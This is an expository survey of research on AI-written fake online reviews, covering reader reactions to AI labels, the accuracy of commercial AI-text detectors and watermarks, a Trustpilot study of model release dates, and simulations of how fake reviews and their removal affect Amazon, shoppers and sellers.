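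The third experiment used 50 real Yelp reviews with no information about the author. ZeroGPT had flagged half of them. Participants were only 6.8 percentage points more likely to think that AI had written most of a flagged review than of an unflagged one. Flagged reviews scored 0.31 points lower for usefulness when participants suspected AI, and about the same as other reviews when they didn't. This fits the idea that suspecting AI lowers ratings, but the researchers asked about AI only after participants had rated each review, so people may also have suspected AI in reviews they already disliked.

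### Liking the text and disliking its source

Readers often like machine-written text when they don't know its source, but rate it lower when they learn or suspect that a machine wrote it. Haverals and Martin found both reactions to the same passages. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with accurate labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels that presented the AI version as the human one.

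The human label in that experiment included Queneau's name, so some people may have chosen the text labelled as his because he is famous. The labels affected language models' choices much more than people's. Across 13 models, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with accurate labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. A platform that uses a language model to rank reviews should probably hide any AI labels from it.

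Disclosure can also change what readers think of the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts, then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of each one. Ratings for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell. They fell furthest for personal and social writing, and less among people who knew more about AI. If reviews work the same way, a label would hurt a review about a family dinner more than one listing a kettle's faults. But these readers had formed an opinion before they learned about the AI, and some may have felt tricked, so a label that readers see first might do less harm.

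For reviews, the evidence doesn't support a general preference for machine text. Reviews written by Yao and colleagues' network scored slightly below human ones, and ChatGPT's rewrites scored about the same as the originals. Experiments with fiction found clearer preferences. None of these experiments measured purchases, so machine-written reviews could still sell more of a product even if readers rate them no higher. A seller can also gain from a fake review that is only about as convincing as an honest one, because of the star rating that comes with it.

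### Should platforms label AI-written reviews?

A platform that labels AI-written reviews will sometimes label human-written ones by mistake. If Yelp had used ZeroGPT to label reviews in the summer of 2023, it would have labelled about 23 of every 1,000, and people would probably have written about 15 of those. Those people would have suffered most, since the ChatGPT label did more damage to human text than to AI text in the first experiment. A better detector would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't show whether the reviewer had been to the restaurant.

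The platform could instead ask reviewers to declare their use of AI. A buyer with shaky English who asked a chatbot for help might declare it, and readers would then trust the review less. A seller posting from fifty fake accounts would not declare it, and readers might even trust the seller's reviews more if they took the missing label as a sign that a person had written them.

Leaving AI text unlabelled avoids these problems and lets platforms benefit from any text that readers like. A platform that takes a commission on sales has an obvious short-term reason to prefer this. Readers will also keep guessing which reviews are AI-written. They guess badly, so they may mistake an honest customer's review for AI text if it is well written or sounds too pleased.

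Labels would probably be more useful if they showed whether the reviewer had the experience described, rather than whether they wrote about it with AI. The second experiment suggests that readers don't much mind AI help if they believe a real customer had the experience. But platforms usually verify only a purchase or visit, so the refunded reviews on Amazon carried the verified label too. Making that label more prominent would restore trust in honest reviews written with a chatbot, but also in the refunded fakes.

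## 2019 to 2026: software that detects AI-written text, and how fakers responded

Shoppers can't reliably tell AI-written reviews from human ones, but software often can. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, one of the first language models to write fluent paragraphs, and researchers soon used it to generate fake reviews. In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022), Kandpal, Jung and colleagues used GPT-2 to write Amazon-style reviews and trained a program to recognise them. The program identified them almost perfectly, while people were much less accurate and often disagreed with one another. The researchers concluded that software can be used to combat machine-written fake reviews.

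Detectors can go out of date quickly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. With its threshold set at the midpoint of its scale, the OpenAI detector labelled 95% of the human-written texts as AI.

### How a trained classifier works

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built one at Pangram Labs, Spero's detection company. They collect human texts and have language models write a counterpart to each on the same subject, so that the classifier learns differences in writing rather than subject. After training it once, they look for human texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, generate counterparts to those too, and train it again. They report that this makes false positives far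 rarer for types of writing with many human examples, such as reviews.

The finished classifier gives each text a score, usually from 0 to 1, and flags it if the score is above some threshold.

Short reviews are hard to identify as AI-written because they contain little evidence. In the Trustpilot data that Lerman and colleagues collected, the average review was 33 words long. If each word makes AI authorship slightly more or less likely, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random variation grows only in proportion to its square root. The evidence is therefore √10, or about 3.2, times as clear relative to the noise in a 330-word review as in a 33-word one. Real classifiers look at more than separate words, but they have the same problem.

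### How accurate the detectors are

Jabarian and Imas started with 1,992 texts that people had written before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews from Yelp. For each one, they had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a text of similar length on the same topic. They then chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that gave the largest value of

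recall − false positive rate

Because they chose the thresholds using the same texts they tested on, these results are probably a little flattering.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors at their default settings. It used 495 passages by well-known writers and text from three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The passages were about 500 words long, which made the test easier than one on shorter texts such as reviews.

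The table shows how the results have changed. The 2023 rows give the shares of pre-ChatGPT reviews that ZeroGPT flagged in Knight and colleagues' data. The 2025 rows come from Jabarian and Imas, and their ranges cover the four language models.

| Date | Generator | Detector | Texts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-2 | Trained for the study | Product reviews | High | Low |
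| 2023 | Unknown | ZeroGPT | Yelp reviews | Unknown | 1.5% |
| 2023 | Unknown | ZeroGPT | Amazon reviews | Unknown | 3% |
| 2025 | Four models | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Amazon reviews, average 80 words | 49–75% | 31% |
| 2025 | Four models | GPTZero | Amazon reviews, average 80 words | 95–99.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | Four models | Originality.ai | Amazon reviews, average 80 words | 98–100% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | Four models | Pangram | Amazon reviews, average 80 words | 99.5–100% | 0.5% |
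| 2025 | Four models | GPTZero | Amazon reviews under 50 words | 87–99% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | Four models | Pangram | Amazon reviews under 50 words | 99–100% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | Four models | GPTZero | Restaurant reviews under 50 words | 80–93% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | Four models | Pangram | Restaurant reviews under 50 words | 93–100% | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Three newer models | Pangram and GPTZero | Prose, about 500 words | 99–100% | 0% |
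| June 2026 | Three newer models | Originality.ai | Prose, about 500 words | Over 99% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Same models, disguising their style | All three | Prose, about 500 words | 82–90% | As above |

Good commercial detectors are much better than human readers, even on short reviews. Originality.ai is missing from the rows for reviews under 50 words because it returned no score for some of them. For a platform, no score may be better than a guess, but it leaves many reviews unchecked.

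The rates for short reviews are also less precise than they look, because only 67 of the human Amazon reviews and 30 of the restaurant reviews had fewer than 50 words. One or two unusual customers could change the rates noticeably.

General-purpose language models have also become better at detecting AI-written text. The models that judged Amazon reviews in early 2025 caught only 9% of the fakes. By November 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the leading models rarely mistook a fully human document for AI, and a model's accuracy closely followed its general ability. In the same study, the latest version of Pangram flagged none of the human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

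### One in 25,000 or one in 50?

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% for English product reviews. Jabarian and Imas found a rate of 1.9% for short Amazon reviews, more than 400 times as high. They also found a rate of 2.4% for GPTZero on Amazon reviews, compared with the 0.08% that the company advertises, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

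Part of the difference for Pangram comes from the threshold. Jabarian and Imas got the best balance on Amazon reviews by flagging anything that scored above 0.008 on Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, but few platforms would accuse a customer over such a low score. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them.

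But this overstates how well Pangram did on reviews. About 60% of the texts were résumés and extracts from novels, typically 800 to 1,000 words long, and Pangram caught virtually all of these. Its average scores for each type of text imply that nearly all of the misses were blog posts and reviews. It must have missed at least 5% of the blog posts and reviews by GPT-4.1, and at least 10% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A platform can keep false positives close to zero, but it will then miss more short fakes.

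Clean results from small tests don't settle the matter either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, 50 of which were Reddit posts. If a detector's false positive rate is f, its chance of getting n human texts right is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would therefore pass this test about 13% of the time. Checking a claimed false-flag rate of one in 25,000 requires tens of thousands of reviews known to be written by people. Reviews posted before ChatGPT's release are the obvious source, since nobody could have used it to write them.

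A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Some detectors label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these human-written essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, its false positive rate rose about tenfold.

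Jabarian and Imas suggest that a platform should decide how many false positives it can accept and then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5% across all types of text, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI text, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of it, because it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, and any threshold strict enough to bring its false positive rate down from 0.7% to the limit also stopped it from flagging anything.

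Price is not a serious obstacle to checking reviews. Jabarian and Imas calculated that checking a million texts of under 50 words would cost about $1,600 with Pangram and $4,000 with GPTZero. At Pangram's price, checking 22 million short reviews, about as many reviews as Yelp received in 2025, would cost roughly $35,000.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the company running a language model adds to its output. In a common design, before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half a new way and makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the words that came from the favoured halves, which make up about half of the words in human writing.

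Suppose the watermark raises this share from 50% to 65%. A detector that flags 33-word reviews with at least 24 words in the favoured halves would wrongly flag 0.7% of reviews written by people. But it would catch only 23% of watermarked reviews, which would have about 21 such words on average. If the reviews were 300 words long, a detector with a false positive rate just under 1% would catch more than 99% of those with the same watermark.

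A stronger watermark would work better on short reviews, but would make the model choose stranger words. Reviews also use many stock phrases. After "I would highly", almost any writer will put "recommend", so the watermark has little room to favour a different word.

A watermark's great advantage is that its false positive rate can be calculated and doesn't depend, as a trained classifier's does, on how well the training examples match real customers' reviews. But a platform can look for a watermark only if the model's owner added one and shares a way to detect it, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out. An honest buyer's review would also carry the watermark if a chatbot that adds one had tidied it up.

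### A million reviews

If π is the prevalence of fakes, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that a platform receives a million reviews, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The results depend heavily on how many of the reviews are fake:

| Prevalence | Fakes flagged | Honest reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
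| 8% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

The detector wrongly flags nearly the same number of honest reviews whether 8% or 0.5% of all reviews are fake. At 8%, the platform removes eight fakes for each honest review, but at 0.5% it removes more than two honest reviews for each fake. The platform doesn't know what share of its reviews are fake, so it can't be sure which ratio applies.

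The people who complain will be a biased sample of those the detector flagged. If half of the honest reviewers complain but only one in ten fakers does, about 39% of complaints will be justified when 8% of reviews are fake, and about 92% when 0.5% are. A complaints team that assumes most complainers are lying would be badly wrong at the lower rate. Honest reviewers also have little proof to offer, since paid reviewers have receipts too and neither can prove who wrote the text.

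When fakes are rare, a platform should therefore respond to a flag by checking the account rather than deleting the review. It could also raise the threshold for flagging. If that lowered the false positive rate to 0.1% and left recall unchanged, precision at 0.5% prevalence would be 82%, though in practice recall would fall somewhat.

A second detector helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of people would both flag the same person once in 10,000 times if their errors were independent, but detectors built in similar ways make similar mistakes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues did not count Pangram's commercial detector as a separate check on its open version because the two programs' errors were too closely related. The behaviour of the reviewer's account is probably more useful as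 a second source of evidence, since it doesn't depend on the review's wording.

A detector can be more reliable for measuring the total amount of AI text than for judging individuals. If it flags a share s of all reviews, the share written by AI is approximately

(s − f) / (r − f)

In the first example above, the detector flags 8.12% of reviews, and the formula gives the correct answer of 8% if AI wrote every fake and no honest review. Visokay and colleagues used a much more elaborate version of this correction, with different error rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of website. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The correction is less reliable when AI-written text is rare, because a small error in the false positive rate can then change the estimate a lot. If the detector flagged 1.445% of reviews, as in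 the second example, and its true false positive rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 0.5% to less than 0.3%.

### Honest reviewers who use chatbots

The million-review example wrongly assumes that AI wrote all of the fakes and that it wrote none of the honest reviews. The Transparency Company was highly confident of finding AI text in less than a quarter of the reviews it suspected were fake.

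Suppose instead that 8% of reviews are fake, AI wrote a quarter of those, and 2% of honest reviewers used a chatbot. The same detector would flag about 18,600 fakes and 25,600 honest reviews. Its precision would drop from 89% to 42%, and it would catch only 23% of the fakes, even though it would recognise AI text as well as before.

Detectors can't easily distinguish reviews written by AI from reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested this on peer reviews of scientific papers. Pangram caught more than 90% of reviews written almost entirely by AI and flagged none of the purely human ones. But Pangram and GPTZero both labelled some of the polished reviews as AI-generated. Shoppers' reviews are much shorter, which probably makes the distinction harder.

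Yelp's rules let it remove such a review anyway. Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI help, so a detector alone can't show that a reviewer has broken their rules.

### Disguised text

Fakers can also try to make AI text harder to recognise. Jabarian and Imas found that commercial rewriting tools lowered detection rates greatly for some detectors but only slightly for Pangram. Tuning a model's style also makes its text harder to detect. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1% of ordinary AI text but 10% to 18% of the disguised text. The misses were concentrated in scientific writing. For blog posts, which are closer to reviews, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%.

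These tests show what fakers could do but don't measure how many do it. Many may not need to, because they can refund real customers for writing reviews or leave star ratings without text.

### Trustpilot after new models came out

Lerman and colleagues looked for signs of fake AI-written reviews without trying to recognise AI-written text. They started with 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of about 137,000 companies from 2023 and 2024. They reasoned that if fakers were using OpenAI's models, reviews should change when OpenAI released a better model or cut its prices. They found ten such dates and compared reviews from the seven days before each one with reviews from the seven days after, which left about 2.8 million reviews of 72,000 companies.

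Other things also change from week to week, so they used verified reviews, which are harder to fake in bulk, as a control. About 60% of the reviews were verified. The effect that the researchers wanted to measure was

(unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

They calculated this for the average rating and for the shares of one-star and five-star reviews, while allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given week. The table gives the effects on unverified reviews, with changes in the shares in percentage points:

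| Dates | Average rating | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| Four with new models only | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |
| Four with price cuts only | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Two with both | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |

The estimates in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Unverified reviews became more negative after OpenAI released new models. The effect was strongest about three to five days after a release, then faded. Before the ten release dates, verified and unverified ratings had moved in parallel, as this method requires.

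The effect is small. Trustpilot's users posted about 56,000 unverified reviews in a typical week of the sample, so an increase of 0.70 percentage points would mean roughly 400 extra one-star reviews after each release. This is a rough estimate, because the analysis weights companies equally whether they received one review on a given day or a hundred. The estimate also excludes fakers who were already using AI before the release and any reviews that Trustpilot removed.

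Price cuts made no difference, which isn't surprising because generating reviews was already cheap. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 33-word review is about 45 tokens, so the text of 10,000 reviews cost around a dollar. Anyone who could afford the accounts to post them could already afford the text. When the researchers analysed the March 2023 price cut alone, they found a significant fall in ratings after it, but OpenAI also first offered ChatGPT's model to outside software developers on that date.

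The evidence from model releases rests on only four dates, and an unrelated event in one of those weeks could have affected thousands of companies at once. When the researchers analysed the dates separately, the one-star share rose by about one percentage point after three of the releases but not after GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that seems well suited to writing reviews. The largest rise wasn't statistically significant, and it followed a model designed for live conversation. OpenAI released that model a week before Christmas, when late parcels could have produced angry reviews anyway. Verified reviews are an imperfect control for such events, because they are much more positive to begin with and may come from different kinds of customers.

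Lerman and colleagues also expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but the unverified reviews became neither more alike nor measurably longer or shorter after the ten dates. They found slightly more days on which a company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews after new models came out, which could be a sign of coordinated posting. This pattern was much less consistent when they looked at each date separately.

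### Attacks on rivals or missing praise

Lerman and colleagues think businesses were probably using AI to attack their competitors, much as small independent hotels seem to have attacked their neighbours on TripAdvisor years before ChatGPT. If Trustpilot catches fake praise, it knows which company benefits, but a fake complaint could have come from any of several rivals or an angry customer. Bad reviews may also affect sales more than good ones do. A convincing complaint needs believable details, so a better model might help more with complaints than with praise.

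Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the effects were clearest for those with the fewest and those with the most. The researchers suggest that a few bad reviews lower a small company's rating more, and that a rival can win more customers from a large one.

Mukherjee (2024), in *Safeguarding Marketing Research*, suggests another motive. Companies use software to analyse reviews of their own products, so a competitor could plant complaints about high prices to trick a company into lowering them. In tests, standard detection methods missed many reviews that AI had altered. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has tried it on Trustpilot.

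The researchers saw only the reviews that Trustpilot's filter had left up, so there is another possible explanation. Perhaps businesses used the new models mostly to praise themselves and less often to attack their rivals, and the filter caught the praise but missed the attacks.

The filter could even have produced the whole pattern without any extra attacks. Suppose that out of 10,000 unverified reviews, 4,000 have one star and 5,000 have five. Two different changes would raise the one-star share by 0.7 points:

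| Change | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers add 118 one-star reviews | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| The filter removes 170 more five-star reviews | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The measured five-star share fell by 0.86 points. This is closer to the second result, but the margin of error easily includes both. For example, the filter might have removed more five-star reviews because fakers had posted a burst of them, and also caught some honest ones.

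Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out changes in filtering. They think a general change is unlikely, because platforms probably react more slowly than fakers and medium-sized companies showed no clear effect. That is reasonable, but an automatic filter can react to a burst of reviews within minutes and might treat large and small companies differently.

The number of reviews could help separate the two explanations, since attacks add reviews and filtering removes them. But the counts of verified and unverified reviews were already following different trends before the ten dates, so the researchers couldn't use them. Trustpilot could check how many five-star reviews it removed in the week after each release.

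## 2023 to 2026: what filtering earns or costs a platform

Fake reviews can lead shoppers to choose a worse product even when a better one costs the same. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues built an imitation of Amazon and had 10,000 people, representative of the UK population, shop on it. Each person picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), browsed five products at the same price and chose one. They had a chance of getting it free, which gave them a reason to choose well. The consumer group Which? funded the study and had rated one product in each category a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three mediocre, but participants didn't see these ratings.

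The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups, which saw different information about the Don't Buy product:

| Group | What people saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | Honest star ratings and informative reviews |
| 2 | Inflated star ratings |
| 3 | Inflated ratings and glowing fake reviews |
| 4 | Inflated ratings and clumsy fakes, some of which admitted that the reviewer was paid |
| 5 | The same as group 3, plus an endorsement from the platform |
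| 6 | The same as group 5, plus a warning about fake reviews and tips for spotting them |

About 10.5% of people in group 1 chose the Don't Buy product. Inflated ratings raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and glowing fake reviews added about another 6, roughly doubling it to 22%. Clumsy fake reviews worked about as well as the glowing ones.

To put a price on these mistakes, the researchers gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asked how much they would pay for each. On this measure, people in group 3 lost about 12 cents of value for every dollar spent. People who didn't trust reviews lost 8 cents, compared with 13 cents for those who did. Frequent online shoppers were hurt more than others, so experience doesn't seem to protect shoppers.

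The warning reduced the loss by 44%, which supports Knapp's case for warning shoppers. However, his model predicts that fakers would adapt, and they couldn't in this experiment.

The 12 cents isn't an estimate of the harm on real marketplaces, because everyone in group 3 saw a bad product with fake reviews and had to choose something, and sellers couldn't change their prices. The experiment also doesn't show what the platform gains or loses.

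### How well shoppers guess who cheats

Gandhi and colleagues estimated the effects on Amazon itself, using about 1,500 products whose sellers researchers had seen recruiting paid reviewers on Facebook. They separated two ways fake reviews change purchases and prices: a misinformation effect from inflated ratings, and a mistrust effect from shoppers' belief that some ratings are fake. The mistrust effect also hurts honest sellers, because shoppers don't know which sellers to suspect.

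In a July 2023 survey to measure mistrust, 401 people each looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated how likely it was that the seller had bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for products whose sellers had bought them and 39% for the others. In a later survey, another 100 people could also read some of the reviews. Those who did gave average answers of 35.2% and 34.8%, so reading the reviews didn't help them tell the two groups of products apart.

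People were suspicious of high ratings, especially when a product had few reviews. On average, they guessed that sellers had bought fake reviews for 31% of Amazon's products, compared with 19% in the researchers' data. But they underestimated the share of fake reviews on a typical one of these products, guessing 38% when the researchers estimated 47%.

The survey paid people for accuracy, but in a way that could have distorted their answers. Someone who answered x% earned x cents if the seller had bought fakes and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. A person who thought the chance was 40% would expect to earn

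0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 cents

by saying so, but 60 cents by answering 0%. Anyone who noticed this had a reason to give an extreme answer. The direct question didn't use this payment scheme and gave a somewhat lower average, so the true level of mistrust is uncertain.

### From a star rating to a purchase

The next step was to work out how mistrust changes what shoppers buy. Gandhi and colleagues define a product's quality, q, as the share of honest customers who would give it five stars. For simplicity, they treat every rating as a mixture of five-star and one-star reviews, so an average of 4.4 stars means that 85% of the reviews are positive. If a share θ of a seller's reviews are fake, then

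share of positive reviews = θ + (1 − θ)q

A shopper who thinks θ is 38% can solve this for q. The shopper doesn't know whether the seller bought fakes, though, and so takes a weighted average of the two possibilities. The table shows the result for products with many reviews, assuming the shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller cheated:

| Rating | Quality if the seller is honest | Quality if the seller bought fakes | Shopper's estimate |
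|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 stars | 85% | 76% | 81% |
| 3.0 stars | 50% | 19% | 38% |

Mistrust therefore harms products with mediocre ratings most. It also protects shoppers only partly. If 47% of the reviews of a 4.4-star kettle are fake, its true quality is about 72%, but a trusting shopper would estimate 85% and a mistrustful one 81%.

The researchers then used weekly data on prices, ratings and sales for 3,832 products to estimate how much shoppers care about quality and price. If V is a product's appeal, which rises with its expected quality and falls with its price, the share of similar shoppers who buy product j is

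e^V(j) / (1 + Σ e^V(k))

where the sum covers all the competing products and the 1 stands for buying none of them. For a typical product, a 10% increase in expected quality raised sales by about 15%, and a 10% price increase lowered them by about 14%.

The researchers used these estimates to simulate removing the fake reviews. Ratings fell by an average of 0.7 stars for products whose sellers had bought them, and sellers then chose new prices. The simulation ran week by week because a product that sells less also gets fewer honest reviews and a lower position in search results in later weeks.

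The researchers estimate that honest customers would give five stars to an average of 41% of purchases from sellers who buy reviews and 64% from other sellers. The true gap may be smaller, because the method for identifying fake reviewers probably flagged some satisfied customers too. Removing those customers' reviews would make the products look worse than they are and exaggerate the misinformation effect.

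### Amazon's revenue in four simulated worlds

Gandhi and colleagues simulated markets with and without fake reviews, each with shoppers who trust ratings and with shoppers who mistrust them. The case with no fakes but continued mistrust represents quiet removal, in which a platform deletes fakes without shoppers learning that ratings have become more reliable. The table gives Amazon's revenue from the products studied in the December 2024 draft, after sellers have adjusted their prices. The last column comes from an earlier version with a smaller sample, which Gandhi and Hollenbeck presented to the FTC as *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (2023).

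| Simulated world | Amazon's revenue, 2024 draft | Change from today, 2024 draft | Change from today, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes and mistrust (today) | $18.59 million | – | – |
| No fakes, mistrust (quiet removal) | $18.44 million | −0.8% | −2.6% |
| No fakes, trust | $18.77 million | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Fakes, trust | $18.90 million | +1.7% | +2.5% |

Removing fake reviews lowers Amazon's revenue by $0.13 million to $0.15 million, whether or not shoppers trust the ratings. Restoring shoppers' trust raises revenue by $0.31 million to $0.33 million, even if the fakes remain. Amazon therefore gains from removing fake reviews only if shoppers notice the removal and believe it.

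If revenue rises in proportion to trust, the share of lost trust that Amazon must win back to break even is

(today − quiet removal) / (no fakes and trust − quiet removal)

This comes to about 45% in the 2024 draft but 93% in the 2023 version. The two versions rank the four worlds in the same order but differ widely on whether a real clean-up would pay.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether fake reviews help Amazon today. The text says they slightly increase Amazon's revenue, but the results table shows revenue about 1% lower with fakes and mistrust than with neither. The abstract of the August 2025 version by Gandhi and colleagues also says that fakes "ultimately harm the platform". Harm is the better-supported conclusion, though the difference is small in both versions.

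### Who else gains and loses

Compared with a world without fake reviews or mistrust, sellers who bought fake reviews sold 25% more units and honest sellers sold 4% fewer. The typical seller who bought reviews charged 23 cents more, while the typical honest seller cut its price by 6 cents to compete. In the 2025 version, sales rose 27.2% for sellers who bought reviews and fell 4.4% for honest sellers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

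Shoppers lost about 0.7% of the total benefit they would otherwise have got from their purchases. The draft gives the average loss as 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another. Both are far less than 12 cents per dollar, which would be about $2.88 on the median product, priced at about $24. One reason is that sellers who bought reviews made only about 16% of the sales in the simulation, whereas everyone in group 3 of the experiment saw a product with fake reviews. Shoppers in the simulation could also buy nothing, and honest sellers cut their prices.

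Some people who buy a product with fake reviews are no worse off because of them. Someone who would have bought a kettle anyway may be disappointed with it, but loses only the amount, if any, by which the reviews led the seller to raise its price. The greater harm falls on people who would otherwise have bought a better kettle or none at all.

In the draft, mistrust by itself made shoppers slightly better off. It led to many mistaken purchases, but most of the mistakes were choices between products of nearly equal value, and sellers that couldn't use good ratings to stand out had to compete more on price. Honest sellers earned lower profits as a result.

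### Advertising the filter

Amazon's short-term revenue would be highest if fake reviews stayed up and shoppers trusted the ratings. Gandhi and colleagues think this probably couldn't last, because shoppers would eventually notice that highly rated products were disappointing. They suggest that a platform in Amazon's position should instead publicise strict rules and clever detection technology, and remove only enough fakes to be believed.

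Amazon still has an incentive to leave fake reviews up, even though they hurt it overall. Removing them increases revenue if publicity restores shoppers' trust, while unpublicised removal only reduces sales. Removing fakes can also be expensive in staff and software, and the simulation leaves out those costs. UCLA Anderson Review says Amazon now removes fakes quietly, so Amazon may be removing more than would maximise its short-term revenue.

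A warning like the one Akesson and colleagues tested would protect shoppers but lower revenue by increasing mistrust. This fits Knapp's view that platforms that profit from sales have little reason to issue such a warning.

Outsiders could change this incentive by measuring how many fakes remain. If shoppers trusted a platform only when independent tests showed that its reviews were reliable, the platform would have to remove fakes to regain their trust. Without such tests, shoppers can't easily tell whether a platform has improved its filter or only its publicity.

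### What the simulation leaves out

The estimates cover one marketplace over a short period and don't account for shoppers who switch to a rival after bad purchases. Small losses of this kind would change the result. In the 2024 draft, quiet removal would pay for itself if it kept Amazon from losing 0.8% of its sales. In the 2023 version, the threshold was about 2.7%.

The simulation also models Amazon's revenue as a flat 10% of sales. This leaves out the cost of returns, which would make fake reviews less attractive to Amazon, and advertising income, which might make them more attractive because sellers who buy reviews often advertise more too.

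The simulation also assumes that the same sellers always buy fakes, but if a platform left fakes up and persuaded shoppers to trust them, more sellers would find fakes worth buying. Gandhi and Hollenbeck listed this among questions still to be studied, along with changes over time and competition between platforms.

The results also do not apply directly to Yelp or Trustpilot, which earn no commission on sales, though trust probably matters at least as much to them.

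### When better detection lowers profit

People may want some AI-written text, which gives platforms another reason to filter less. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform, such as YouTube, that takes a share of creators' earnings. The model covers AI-made content in general rather than reviews.

In the model, something made by a person is worth 1 to viewers. Something made by AI is worth v, which may be higher or lower, and costs the creator less to produce. If the platform labels it as AI-made, viewers value it at only f × v, where f is between 0 and 1 and depends on the audience. Experiments with AI labels on reviews have found a similar discount. If the platform's detector correctly identifies AI content with probability β, the content's expected value is

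v × (1 − β + βf)

When v is low, creators may use AI because it is cheap, even though viewers like the result less. The platform gets a share of the lower earnings but none of the savings. Better detection leads some creators to make their own content again, which raises the platform's profit. When v is high, creators use AI anyway, and better detection mainly results in more labels that put viewers off. If every creator uses AI and all values of f are equally common, the average value is v × (1 − β/2), so any improvement in the detector lowers profit.

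To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the platform takes 30% of earnings, human work costs the creator 0.5 and AI costs a fifth of that. Solving the model gives these average values per item, of which the platform gets its 30%:

| Value of unlabelled AI content | Detector is right 60% of the time | Detector is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.19 |

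The better detector raises the platform's income by 14% when AI content is slightly worse than human work, but lowers it by 15% when AI content is twice as good.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) cites a similar result from a 2025 model by Chen, Ke and Shin, in which the most accurate detector isn't necessarily best for the platform.

### From deterrence to no enforcement

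Wu and colleagues also considered a platform that requires creators to declare their use of AI and penalises those it catches hiding it. Viewers value the exposed content even less than content that was openly labelled. Creators declare their use of AI if their audiences don't mind it. If their audiences dislike it, they either make the content themselves or hide the AI and risk being caught.

The penalty that is best for the platform depends on how good AI content is. The next table uses the same costs as before, a detector that is right 60% of the time, and an extra 20% loss of value when viewers learn that a creator hid the use of AI. Penalties are on a scale where human work has a value of 1.

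| Value of unlabelled AI content | Best penalty | What creators do | Average value with the rule | Average value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | Nobody hides AI use | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 11% hide it | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1.6 | 0 | Most hide it | 1.05 | 1.12 |

At first the platform sets a penalty just high enough to stop everyone from hiding AI use. As AI improves, hiding its use becomes more tempting, so the penalty has to rise. When AI's value reaches 1.4, a penalty of 0.56 would deter everyone, but it would also discourage some creators from making content that viewers like. The platform sets the penalty at 0.50 instead and accepts that some creators will hide their AI use. At 1.6 it stops enforcing the rule, because the loss of good content now outweighs the benefit of penalties.

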